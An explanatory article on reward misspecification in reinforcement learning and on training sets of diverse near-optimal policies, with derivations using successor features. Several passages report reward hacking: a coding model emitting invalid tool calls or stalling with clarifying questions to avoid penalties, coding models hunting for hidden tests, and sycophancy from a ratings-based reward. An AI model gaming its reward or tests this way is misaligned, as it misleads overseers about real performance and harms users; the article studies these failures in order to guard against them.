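# Keeping many near-optimal policies as protection against a wrong reward

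## Wrong rewards, and how a policy is described by what it visits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, the reward, as it can. The agent acts according to its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in every situation the agent may meet. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way. The method depends on a reward that captures what people want, and rewards often fail to do so. One proposed protection is to train several policies that all score nearly as well as possible but behave differently, and to choose among them once people know more about what they wanted.

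### Proxy reward and true reward

Designers write a reward as a formula or fit it to human judgements, and they tend to reward what is easy to measure instead of what matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose designers care about users' well-being but reward clicks or watch time, because well-being is hard to measure. The reward function that the agent trains on is the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express what people want, and nobody has it during training. Reward misspecification is any difference between the two that changes which policies are best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any change in the ranking of policies, even one far below the top. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns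 a high proxy reward by behaviour that is poor under the true reward.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a wrong reward in the training of Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor. The developers turned users' reactions into rewards and released an updated model as often as every five hours. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to emit a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that other software executes. The developers at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call avoided the negative reward that a failed task could earn. Composer learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

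Another loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it was not penalized for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Because asking is often the right thing to do, the problem would have been hard to see in a single conversation. The developers noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward before the rate of editing collapsed.

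Newer models still do this. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for the answer in the project's history or in files that might hold hidden tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and links reinforcement learning to substantially higher rates of hacking on identical tasks.

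A wrong reward can also look harmless at first. Early in training, the proxy and the true reward usually rise together, but with more training the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called overoptimization, and researchers have fitted scaling laws to it for language models. Pan and colleagues produced it in a traffic simulator, where the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to let a car merge from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Five of the nine wrong rewards that Pan and colleagues built led to a fall in the true reward.

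In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random in small artificial worlds and increased the pressure to optimise the proxy step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The effect therefore doesn't require specially constructed examples, but randomly drawn rewards are a poor guide to how often a carefully designed one will fail.

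### Occupancy measures

A score does not show how a policy earned it, so comparing the behaviour of two policies requires a description of what each one does. The standard description comes from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent in its environment. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

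The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, as a share of the discounted time:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, the steps carry weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The factor 1 − γ = 0.1 brings the total back to 1, so that the entries of d are shares. Without discounting, d is simply the long-run share of time. The value of the policy is then an average of the rewards, weighted by these shares:

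v = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove this for both the discounted and the undiscounted case in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Values in this form are per-step averages. Some authors, including Karwowski and colleagues, leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their values are discounted totals, which are ten times as large when γ is 0.9. The choice makes no substantive difference, but numbers from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

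### Successor features

An occupancy measure has one entry for every pair of state and action, which for a robot or a language model is far too many to work with. The usual remedy is to assume that rewards depend on a short list of recorded quantities, the features φ(s, a), and that a reward is a weighted sum of them: r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), with one weight in w for each feature. For simulated walking robots, the features may be the positions and velocities of the joints. The successor features ψ of a policy are the averages of these quantities over its occupancy measure, ψ = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a). Because the weights are the same in every state, they come out of the sum:

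v = Σ d(s, a) · (w · φ(s, a)) = w · Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a) = ψ · w.

Take a robot that cleans an office, with two recorded features. The first is 1 in every step in which the robot cleans a dirty tile and 0 otherwise; the second is 1 in every step in which it blocks someone's way. A direct policy drives straight down the busy corridor. A roundabout policy steers clear of people and loses some time. Suppose that their occupancy measures, grouped by kind of step, are these:

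| Kind of step | φ | Direct policy | Roundabout policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, blocking someone | (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cleaning, blocking nobody | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Moving, blocking someone | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Moving, blocking nobody | (0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The direct policy cleans in 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 of its steps and blocks someone in 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so its ψ is (0.50, 0.40). The roundabout policy's ψ is (0.45, 0.10). Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning a tile and −0.1 for blocking someone, so its weights are (1, −0.1). The direct policy is then worth 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 per step and the roundabout policy 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44. But suppose the people in the office mind being blocked five times as much as the engineer assumed, so the true weights are (1, −0.5). Under the true reward, the direct policy is worth only 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 per step and the roundabout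 policy 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The roundabout policy is therefore about 4% worse than the direct policy under the proxy reward but a third better under the true reward.

Once ψ is known, computing the policy's value under any weights on the same features takes one multiplication per feature, with no new training or robot runs. However, ψ omits anything that φ does not record. Giving every state-action pair its own feature avoids this loss, because ψ is then the occupancy measure again and every reward on states and actions is linear in the features, but ψ then needs one entry for every pair.

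### Why the achievable set is convex

Suppose the cleaning robot tosses a coin each morning and follows the direct policy on heads and the roundabout policy on tails. Its average occupancy measure is halfway between those of the two policies, and so are its successor features, at (0.475, 0.25). A biased coin gives another point on the line segment between the two policies. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so when policies can randomise, the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, as do the achievable successor features ψ.

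This argument has a small gap: a robot that remembers its morning coin toss is not strictly following a policy, because its actions depend on the toss as well as the state. The argument still holds because occupancy measures satisfy a balance condition, which requires the share of time spent in a state to equal the share from starting there plus the discounted share from arriving there.

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Pr(start in s) + γ · Σ Pr(s follows s′, a′) · d(s′, a′)

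Here the last sum runs over all earlier states s′ and actions a′. The equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Any solution d gives an ordinary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σₐ d(s, a). The policy obtained from the average has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss. In each state, it weights the two policies' choices by how often each policy visits that state, rather than always mixing them equally. If the direct policy visits a state four times as often as the roundabout one, its choice there gets four times the weight.

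A finite world has only finitely many deterministic policies, and their occupancy measures are scattered points. Karwowski and colleagues describe the set achievable with randomisation as the convex hull of those points, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward corresponds to a direction, and its best policy is at a corner furthest in that direction. They use this geometry to explain overoptimization. A proxy that points only slightly away from the true reward may share its best corner, but past a critical angle, training on the proxy ends at a different one.

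### Training several policies and choosing later

Ordinary training would keep the direct policy of the cleaning robot and discard the roundabout one, which is slightly worse under the proxy and better for the people in the office. The proposal is to keep both. It has three steps:

1. Train several policies that behave differently, each near-optimal, which means that its proxy value is at least a share α, for example 0.9, of the best achievable.
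2. Keep all of them, as a policy set.
3. After training, let a selector, who may be a person or a fixed rule, pick one with the help of whatever people have learned about the true reward.

If the direct policy is the best available under the proxy, α = 0.9 sets the threshold at 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.414, and the roundabout policy exceeds it with 0.44. (Defining the threshold as a share of the best value works only when that value is positive.) Whether a set contains a good policy depends on how far the true reward is from the proxy.

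The constraint comes from Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021). In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, they train policies one after another, making each as different as possible from its predecessors in ψ. They compare the resulting set to a financial portfolio, which carries less risk when it is diverse. They list exploration, transfer to new tasks and robustness among its uses, though a wrong reward was not their main concern. The selector appears earlier, in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019), where an expert can look through a collection of near-optimal policies to see the reasonable solutions to a problem. One of the tests is a healthcare task. If the selector knows the true weights w, the rule in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) is to compute ψ · w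 for every policy in the set and choose the policy with the largest value.

A single policy could randomise among the alternatives, which would avoid having to choose one, but it would earn only the average of their values. The coin-tossing robot earns 0.35 under the true reward, more than the direct policy and less than the roundabout one. Randomising is useful when the same question comes up many times. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy against a distribution of rewards. For each reward they draw, they score a batch of sampled answers by the best one in it. If there are m equally likely rewards and each favours a different answer, the best policy under this objective gives each of those answers probability 1/m. Someone still has to pick from the batch, and the alternatives are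 individual answers, whereas a policy set lets people examine a few complete policies before committing to one.

### Three kinds of failure

A set of policies could help when the reward is misspecified, either because it puts wrong weights on recorded features or because it omits a feature that matters. It could also help when the environment changes after training, which is not reward misspecification.

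The cleaning robot's proxy had wrong weights, with a penalty of 0.1 for blocking someone when it should have been 0.5. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

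Changing the weights cannot correct for a feature that φ omits. If the robot's brush scratches the floor and no sensor registers scratches, no choice of weights on the two recorded features can express the damage, and two policies with the same ψ may scratch the floor by quite different amounts. If φ contains a quantity that the proxy formula leaves out, the proxy has only given that quantity a wrong weight of zero. This would have been true of commute time, which the traffic reward of Pan and colleagues ignored, had it been among the recorded features. Recording more features can therefore turn an omission into a wrong weight, which is easier to correct. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins because a reward for a "nerdy" personality favoured such words, which nobody had known. The company found the cause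 only after it compared the rewards of answers with and without these words. The answers with creatures tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

The environment can change even when the reward weights are right. If the office gets a thick carpet, for example, the robot slows down and ψ is no longer what it was in training. Composer's developers faced a similar gap between simulated and real coding environments, mainly because users are much harder to simulate than computers. A set of different policies may well contain one that copes with the new conditions. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. They trained simulated bodies to stand and walk in several different ways, then altered the environment or the body, and found that the set was robust. But the task stayed the same throughout, so their experiments are not evidence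 that a set protects against a wrong reward.

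## When a set of near-optimal policies contains a good one

A policy set helps against a wrong reward only if it contains a policy that does well under the true reward and the selector picks that policy. Suppose a robot delivers packages in a building with an east and a west office, and its proxy reward is the number of packages it delivers per hour. The recorded features are packages, noise in the east office and noise in the west office. Training has produced three policies:

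| Policy | ψ (packages, east noise, west noise) | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (100, 10, 0) | 100 | 70 |
| P2 | (98, 0, 10) | 98 | 98 |
| P3 | (95, 5, 5) | 95 | 80 |

With α = 0.9, the threshold is 90 packages, and all three policies pass. For the last column, we assume that people in the east office need quiet, so the true reward is packages minus three times the east noise, with weights (1, −3, 0).

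Training on the proxy alone produces P1, which has a true value of 70. A selector who has learned about the east office picks P2 and gets 98. A selector who draws a policy at random gets (70 + 98 + 80) / 3, or about 82.7, on average. A selector who uses the proxy to choose picks P1 again and gets 70, so training the two extra policies doesn't improve the result.

Whether the random draw offers any protection depends on which office needs quiet. If it had been the west office, P1, P2 and P3 would have been worth 100, 68 and 80. The random draw would again have averaged 82.7, while training on the proxy alone would have given 100. The dependable gain comes from the selector learning which office is sensitive. If the two offices are equally likely to be the sensitive one, the best single policy is P1, with an average of 85. A selector who finds out after training gets either 98 or 100, for an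 average of 99. GX-Chen and colleagues train for an average of this kind.

In this example, the set happened to contain P2. The two derivations below give conditions under which a set is guaranteed to contain a good policy.

### Derivation 1: how loose the threshold must be

Write w_proxy and w_true for the two sets of weights, and ψ_proxy and ψ_true for the successor features of the proxy-best and the truly best policy. The length ‖x‖ of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Assume that the weights differ by at most ε in length, so that ‖w_proxy − w_true‖ ≤ ε. The truly best policy then gives up this much proxy value:

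w_proxy · (ψ_proxy − ψ_true) = w_true · (ψ_proxy − ψ_true) + (w_proxy − w_true) · (ψ_proxy − ψ_true)

The first term on the right is zero or negative, because no policy beats the truly best one under the true weights. The second is at most the product of the two lengths, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

proxy loss of the truly best policy ≤ ε‖ψ_proxy − ψ_true‖.

If v* is the best achievable proxy value, the set is guaranteed to contain the truly best policy for any α up to 1 − ε‖ψ_proxy − ψ_true‖ / v*. Nobody knows ψ_true in advance, but a designer can replace ‖ψ_proxy − ψ_true‖ with its largest possible value, which is at most √k for k features that each lie between 0 and 1.

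The bound can be much larger than the actual loss. Suppose P1 is the best possible policy under the proxy and P2 is the best under the true reward. The weights differ by 3 and the successor features by (2, 10, −10), which has length 14.3, so the bound is 42.8 packages, while the actual loss is 2. Setting α from the bound gives 0.57, though 0.98 would have been enough. Part of the gap comes from the west noise, which adds to the distance although neither reward depends on it. Most of it comes from dropping the first term, which is −28 here because P1's true value is 28 lower than P2's.

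Keeping that term gives a stronger bound. The truly best policy's proxy loss plus its true gain over the proxy-best policy is at most ε‖ψ_proxy − ψ_true‖. At the distance between P1 and P2, a truly best policy that delivered 40 fewer packages than P1 could be at most 2.8 better than P1 under the true reward, so a threshold that excludes it does little harm.

The length of the difference is also a crude measure of how wrong a proxy is. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that two rewards can be far apart by this measure and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite order. The first happens when one reward is 10 times the other, and the second when a tiny reward is compared with its negative. For the robot, dividing the true weights by ten gives (0.1, −0.3, 0), which expresses the same preferences but is only 0.95 from the proxy's (1,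 0, 0). The bound drops from 42.8 to 13.6, and the α it requires rises to 0.86. In general, rescaling the true weights can reduce the distance to ‖w_proxy‖ · sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, if θ is below 90 degrees.

The distance that Skalse and colleagues propose ignores scale and other differences between rewards that don't change the ranking of policies. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it when the agent leaves them, so that every policy's total changes by the same amount. They prove that their distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. The simple bound derived here is only an upper bound, so there may be no loss even when ε is large.

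### Derivation 2: how close the set must come

A threshold that admits the truly best policy doesn't ensure that training finds it. Suppose that some policy in the set, with successor features ψᵢ, lies within η of the truly best one, so that ‖ψ_true − ψᵢ‖ ≤ η. Its shortfall under the true reward is

w_true · ψ_true − w_true · ψᵢ = w_true · (ψ_true − ψᵢ) ≤ η‖w_true‖.

The best member of the set does at least as well, so it also loses at most η‖w_true‖. If the robot's set contained only P1 and P3, the member nearest to P2 would be P3, at a distance of 7.7. The true weights have length 3.2, so the bound would be 24.3. The actual loss would be 98 − 80 = 18.

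Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same inequality for a program that learns from an expert's demonstrations. One of their examples is highway driving. They could drive well but were not confident they could write down the right weights for speed, following distance and so on. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the widest margin, trains a policy for those weights and adds it to the set. When the algorithm stops, the set contains, for any weights of length at most 1, a policy that comes within a chosen tolerance of the expert under those weights. The designer can then inspect the policies and pick one.

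Abbeel and Ng show that with k features, the designer has to inspect at most k + 1 policies. They mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average features come close to the expert's. By Carathéodory's theorem, such a mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. The mixture's value is an average of its members' values, so at least one member does as well as the mixture.

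This small number depends on the demonstrations, which show where the target is. Without them, the set has to come close to every policy that might be the best. Both derivations also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features. If part of the reward is not captured by any feature, Abbeel and Ng find that their guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest value of that part.

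### How many policies it takes to cover the region

The successor features of all near-optimal policies form a region, the part of the achievable set where the proxy value is at least αv*. If every point in this region lies within η of the successor features of some kept policy, the second derivation applies whichever near-optimal policy is truly best. The smallest number of policies that achieves this is the region's covering number at radius η.

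Covering numbers grow exponentially with the number of features n. A ball of radius η has ηⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes at least (1/η)ⁿ of the smaller ones. Vershynin (2025) proves this lower limit and an upper limit of (2/η + 1)ⁿ in *High-Dimensional Probability*. For η = 1/4, the number of policies needed is between 16 and 81 with two features, and between about one million and 3.5 billion with ten. Better training methods cannot reduce the lower limit, because it depends only on volume.

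A narrow region needs far fewer policies. According to the lecture notes *Random Process and Metric Entropy* by Chen and Wang (2022), a region of any shape needs at least (1/η)ⁿ times its volume, where volume is measured relative to a unit ball. If the region is convex and contains a ball of radius η, (3/η)ⁿ times that volume is enough. A direction in which all near-optimal policies agree to well within η adds little to the count, because one policy covers the whole width. The exponent therefore depends mainly on the number of directions in which near-optimal policies differ substantially, which can be much smaller than the number of features.

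The robot has three features, but P1, P2 and P3 all make a total noise of 10. Suppose the robot's motor is equally loud everywhere, so a policy can only shift noise from one office to the other. The possible splits then form a line, and every split is within about 3.5 of one of the three policies. With twenty offices, the noise could shift in nineteen independent directions, and the exponential growth would return.

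The set also doesn't need to cover the whole region if it contains every corner of the achievable set that lies there, because some corner is always best under a linear reward. P3 is not a corner, because a robot that tosses a coin between P1 and P2 each morning averages (99, 5, 5), which is four more packages than P3 for the same noise. No linear reward that values packages makes P3 the best choice. P3 becomes useful only if the true reward is not linear in these features, for example if people complain whenever the noise in their office exceeds 6, which would happen every day with the coin-tossing robot.

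Multi-objective reinforcement learning involves several rewards whose relative weights are not fixed. A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) defines an approximate version, in which the best policy in the set for any weights falls short of the optimum by at most a fixed amount. This requires similar values but not similar behaviour, so it can take fewer policies than a cover of the region.

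The exact set can still be huge. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes environments with only two objectives in which the number of corners grows faster than any power of the number of states. An approximate set can be much smaller. If all values lie between 1 and K, and a factor of 1 + δ in each objective is close enough, a grid argument in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives an upper limit of ⌈log K / log(1 + δ)⌉ⁿ policies for n objectives. For K = 100 and a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 49ⁿ, which is 2,401 for two objectives and 282 million for five. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the environment, but it grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The running time in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) is also exponential in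 the number of rewards, but polynomial in the size of the environment.

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) considers m known rewards and a simulator that samples what follows any state and action. The number of samples that is enough to find a near-optimal policy for every weighted average of the rewards grows only with the logarithm of m. An engineer could therefore keep the data instead of the policies and compute a policy once the weights are known. But someone then has to state the weights, whereas someone choosing from a set of policies may only need to recognise good behaviour.

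### The trade-off in choosing α

A low α makes it more likely that the region includes the truly best policy, but it also enlarges the region, so a set of fixed size covers it less closely. For the robot, any α above 0.98 excludes P2, so no selector can do better than P1 or a similar policy.

A lower α makes the region wider and harder to cover. Suppose a single sharp corner is best under the proxy. While the region stays close to that corner, its width in every direction is proportional to 1 − α, so going from α = 0.95 to α = 0.9 doubles every width. The designer must then accept twice the distance η or train about 2ⁿ times as many policies, which is 1,024 times as many for ten features. If the proxy ignores a feature altogether, policies that differ widely in it may tie for best, and the region is wide even at α = 1.

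A strict threshold can do only limited harm. By the stronger form of the first derivation, a truly best policy that misses the threshold beats the proxy-best policy by less than ε‖ψ_proxy − ψ_true‖ − (1 − α)v* under the true reward. Since the set always contains the proxy-best policy, excluding the truly best one loses less than this amount. Lowering α makes sense if the designer expects the proxy to be badly wrong and has the resources to train and inspect enough policies.

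Keeping a diverse set can also lose value when the proxy was right. Behaving differently usually lowers proxy value, so a method that trains for difference will tend to use up whatever slack α allows. With α = 0.9, a selector who picks badly can then lose up to a tenth of the achievable value. Zahavy and colleagues note that with non-negative rewards, α = 0 removes the constraint. When they trained a simulated walker without access to the task's reward, it learned to kneel backwards, crawl and do flick-flack jumps, which are varied behaviours but of little use if the goal is walking.

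*Multiple Plans are Better than One* (Ghasemi, Crafts and colleagues, 2020) also describes a way to find a small set of policies from which a person can choose according to preferences that the reward leaves out, but it uses no threshold. The method maximises the set's average reward plus λ times the average difference between the members' occupancy measures. Raising λ has roughly the same effect as lowering α, but a policy can score badly and still be in the set if it is different enough from the others. With α, every policy that meets the constraint has a known minimum proxy value, so α is easier to reason about when the proxy is mostly right.

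### How many near-optimal policies a task admits

Published counts of near-optimal policies come from toy problems, and there seem to be none for a deployed robot or a language model. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) measures the variety of near-optimal policies by the covering number of their occupancy measures. In one of its examples, an agent crosses a square grid between opposite corners and receives a reward only at the goal, so every shortest route is optimal. There are 20 such routes on a 4×4 grid, 252 on a 6×6 grid and 3,432 on an 8×8 grid.

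These routes can differ a lot from one another. Shihab and colleagues found that only 16 of the 252 routes on the 6×6 grid share at least half of their steps with the route that goes all the way right and then all the way down, and the 16 include that route itself. Whether the variety matters depends on the features. If people care only about how long the agent spends beside one wall, the 252 routes fall into a handful of groups, and one policy from each group is enough.

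In experiments with simulated bodies, the variety differs a lot between tasks. In the work that introduced the threshold, Zahavy and colleagues used α = 0.9 and obtained eight policies for a two-legged walker that had to stand. The walker stood on both legs or on either one, lifted the free leg forwards or backwards, spread its legs or stamped. In simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they saw mainly mirror images, with one policy moving clockwise and the next anticlockwise, and later policies were harder to tell apart by eye. They judged the differences only by looking at the motion, and the size of the set they show doesn't measure how many ways there are to stand.

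Repeating the same training is a poor way to find this variety. When Zahavy and colleagues trained a simulated dog to stand without any incentive to differ, it stood on four legs every time, but with the incentive it also learned to stand on three. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, each from a different random start. The 82 networks that reliably completed five jobs behaved identically, although many of them relied on different features of the state. All 100 had learned to imitate the same expert, so this result is no evidence that the task has only one good solution. But because the 82 policies behave identically, they have identical successor features and protect against a wrong reward no better than one of them would alone. Their internal differences affected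 their behaviour only when Gross and colleagues changed the task. Of five such networks tested on seven jobs instead of five, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one 18% and two never.

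## Building a policy set against the worst-case reward

Repeating the same training rarely produces different policies, so a designer needs a rule for what to train next. In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy and colleagues find the reward under which the current set does worst, train a policy for that reward and add it to the set. They use no proxy and no threshold α. They assume the environment stays the same and every reward is a weighted sum of d known features, but the weight vector can point in any direction.

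### Set-max policies and generalized policy improvement

A set's value depends on how someone uses it after learning the weights. The simplest rule, described earlier, is to follow the policy with the largest ψ · w from start to finish. Zahavy and colleagues call this the set-max policy.

A set improving policy combines the members and does at least as well as each of them under every w. The set-max policy qualifies because its value under each w equals that of the best member. All other set improving policies do at least as well as the set-max policy, so any worst-case guarantee for it applies to them too. Choosing a member at random doesn't qualify, because it does worse than the best member unless they all tie.

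Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is a set improving policy that often does better. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value, under w, of taking action a in state s and then following policy i. In each state, GPI takes the action with the largest Qᵢ(s, a) across all members. It can switch between members during a run and may take an action that no member would have taken. It never does worse than the best member, because taking the GPI action and then following the member with the largest Qᵢ for that action is worth at least as much as following any one member from that state. Applying GPI again in later states cannot lower this value.

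The difference between GPI and the set-max rule can be large. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) trained policies for Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine collects one of ten treasures and pays a penalty for every step. Any of the ten can be the best choice, depending on how treasure is weighted against time. Three trained policies were enough for GPI to behave optimally under every weighting, while the set-max rule needed 13 rounds of training to complete its set.

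For protection against a wrong reward, though, the set-max policy is more relevant than GPI. GPI needs the true weights as numbers and produces behaviour nobody has watched in advance. A person who looks at a few complete policies and picks one gets at most the set-max value.

### The objective and the algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues want the set of n policies that solves this problem:

max over sets of n policies · min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 · max over i of (ψᵢ · w)

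It is easiest to read from the right. For given weights, the selector takes the best member of the set. Taking the minimum over the weights then gives the worst case, where even the best member does badly. The designer chooses the set first, without knowing the weights, and tries to make this minimum as high as possible. Limiting the weights to length 1 excludes no preferences, because only their direction matters.

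Searching through all possible sets would be too hard, so the algorithm adds one policy at a time:

1. Draw random weights and train a first policy for them.
2. Find the weights w̄ in the unit ball that make the largest of ψ₁ · w, …, ψₙ · w as small as possible. Call this smallest value v̄, the worst-case value of the set.
3. Train a new policy on the reward w̄ · φ, with any reinforcement learning method, and measure its ψ.
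4. If the new policy earns more than v̄ under w̄, add it to the set and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. Nearly all the computing time goes into training the policies.

The smallest example is a world with one state and two actions, where each action has its own feature. Always taking the first action gives ψ = (1, 0), and always taking the second gives (0, 1). If the random weights in step 1 give the first action the higher reward, the set starts with only the policy that always takes it. The worst weights for this set are (−1, 0), so v̄ = −1. The second action is worth 0 under these weights, so the algorithm adds the policy that always takes it. The worst weights are now (−1/√2, −1/√2), under which both actions are worth −1/√2, or about −0.71. Every other policy is a mixture of the two actions and earns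 the same, so the algorithm stops.

The second action joined the set because the length of w is limited. Weights that minimize one member's reward use up that length, leaving none to lower the reward of a member with different features. If each weight could instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and no feature were negative, the worst-case reward would weight every feature at −1 whatever the set contained, so the algorithm would add at most one policy after the first.

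### Guarantees and limits

Adding a policy to a set never lowers v̄, and Zahavy and colleagues prove that each policy the algorithm adds strictly raises it. Their proof depends on w̄ being the only weight vector in the ball where the set's value is v̄, which they show for non-negative features. The new policy raises the set's value at w̄, and the value was already above v̄ everywhere else in the ball, so the new minimum is higher.

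They also prove that when the algorithm stops, adding any single policy would not raise v̄. Adding several wouldn't either, because the algorithm stops when the best of all policies earns only v̄ under w̄, and no set of policies can earn more than that under w̄.

When exactly one feature equals 1 in each step and the others are 0, v̄ can't exceed −1/√d. The entries of ψ are then shares of time that add up to 1, so if all weights are −1/√d, which gives w a length of 1, every policy earns −1/√d. A set of d policies reaches this upper bound if each spends all its time on a different feature. The set's value is then the largest weight, and a weight vector of length at most 1 can't have every entry below −1/√d. The two-action world is the case d = 2. With d = 100 the bound rises to −0.1, but only because the same total length is spread over more weights, so values of v̄ for different numbers of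 features are not comparable.

The active policies are the members that tie for best under w̄. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the designer can delete all the others to save memory without changing v̄. But an inactive policy can still be the best member under the true reward, so a designer who distrusts the proxy has reason to keep it.

### Experiments

Zahavy and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a 10×10 grid where an agent collects items. There were five features, one for each of four kinds of item and one for empty cells. The weights determined which items the agent should collect and which it should avoid. The worst-case value rose with every added policy until it reached −0.45, the ceiling for five features. The policies also behaved differently, with one visiting only empty cells and another going mainly for two of the four kinds of item.

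They then compared the algorithm with two simpler ways to build a set, one that trained a policy for each feature in turn and one that trained policies for random weights. With ten features, both produced sets with a lower worst-case value than the algorithm's set of the same size.

Zahavy and colleagues also ran a harder test, measuring average performance, which the algorithm was not designed to improve. They drew 500 rewards at random from the unit ball and used the set-max policy for each one. The algorithm needed 2 policies to reach an average value of 0.07, while the simpler methods needed 4. To reach 0.1, it needed 4, while the simpler methods needed 7 and 9. Zahavy and colleagues concede that the gain in value at a fixed number of policies can look small. But needing only about half as many policies is useful if a person has to look at every one before choosing.

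The last experiments used six simulated bodies: Acrobot, Cheetah, Fish, Hopper, Pendulum and Walker. The features were positions and velocities, from 3 for the pendulum to 24 for the walker, and the algorithm had no access to any task's reward. The worst-case value again rose as the algorithm added policies. For the more complex bodies, it learned distinct ways of moving and some poses that Zahavy and colleagues compare to yoga. These experiments show that the method produces variety, but they don't test whether someone with a particular task in mind would find a good policy among the results.

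### One randomised policy has the same worst-case value

Later the same year, Zahavy and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the objective in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*. A single policy that can randomise reaches the same worst-case value as the best set of policies.

The proof takes one line. Let C be the set of all mixtures of ψ₁, …, ψₙ, and let w range over the unit ball. Then

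min_w maxᵢ ψᵢ · w = min_w max_{ψ in C} ψ · w = max_{ψ in C} min_w ψ · w = −min_{ψ in C} ‖ψ‖.

The first step holds because no mixture has a higher value than its best member. The second uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which lets the minimum and maximum swap when the value is linear in ψ and in w, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The third holds because the lowest value of ψ · w in the ball is −‖ψ‖, which occurs when w points directly away from ψ.

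The left side is the worst-case value of the set, and the right side is the worst-case value of the single mixture with the shortest ψ. That mixture corresponds to an ordinary policy because of the balance equations given earlier. The same reasoning applies to the set of all achievable policies, so no set of any size has a higher worst-case value than the single policy with the shortest achievable ψ.

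In the two-action world, the even mixture has ψ = (½, ½), whose length is √(¼ + ¼) = 1/√2. Its worst-case value is therefore −1/√2, the same as that of the set with both actions.

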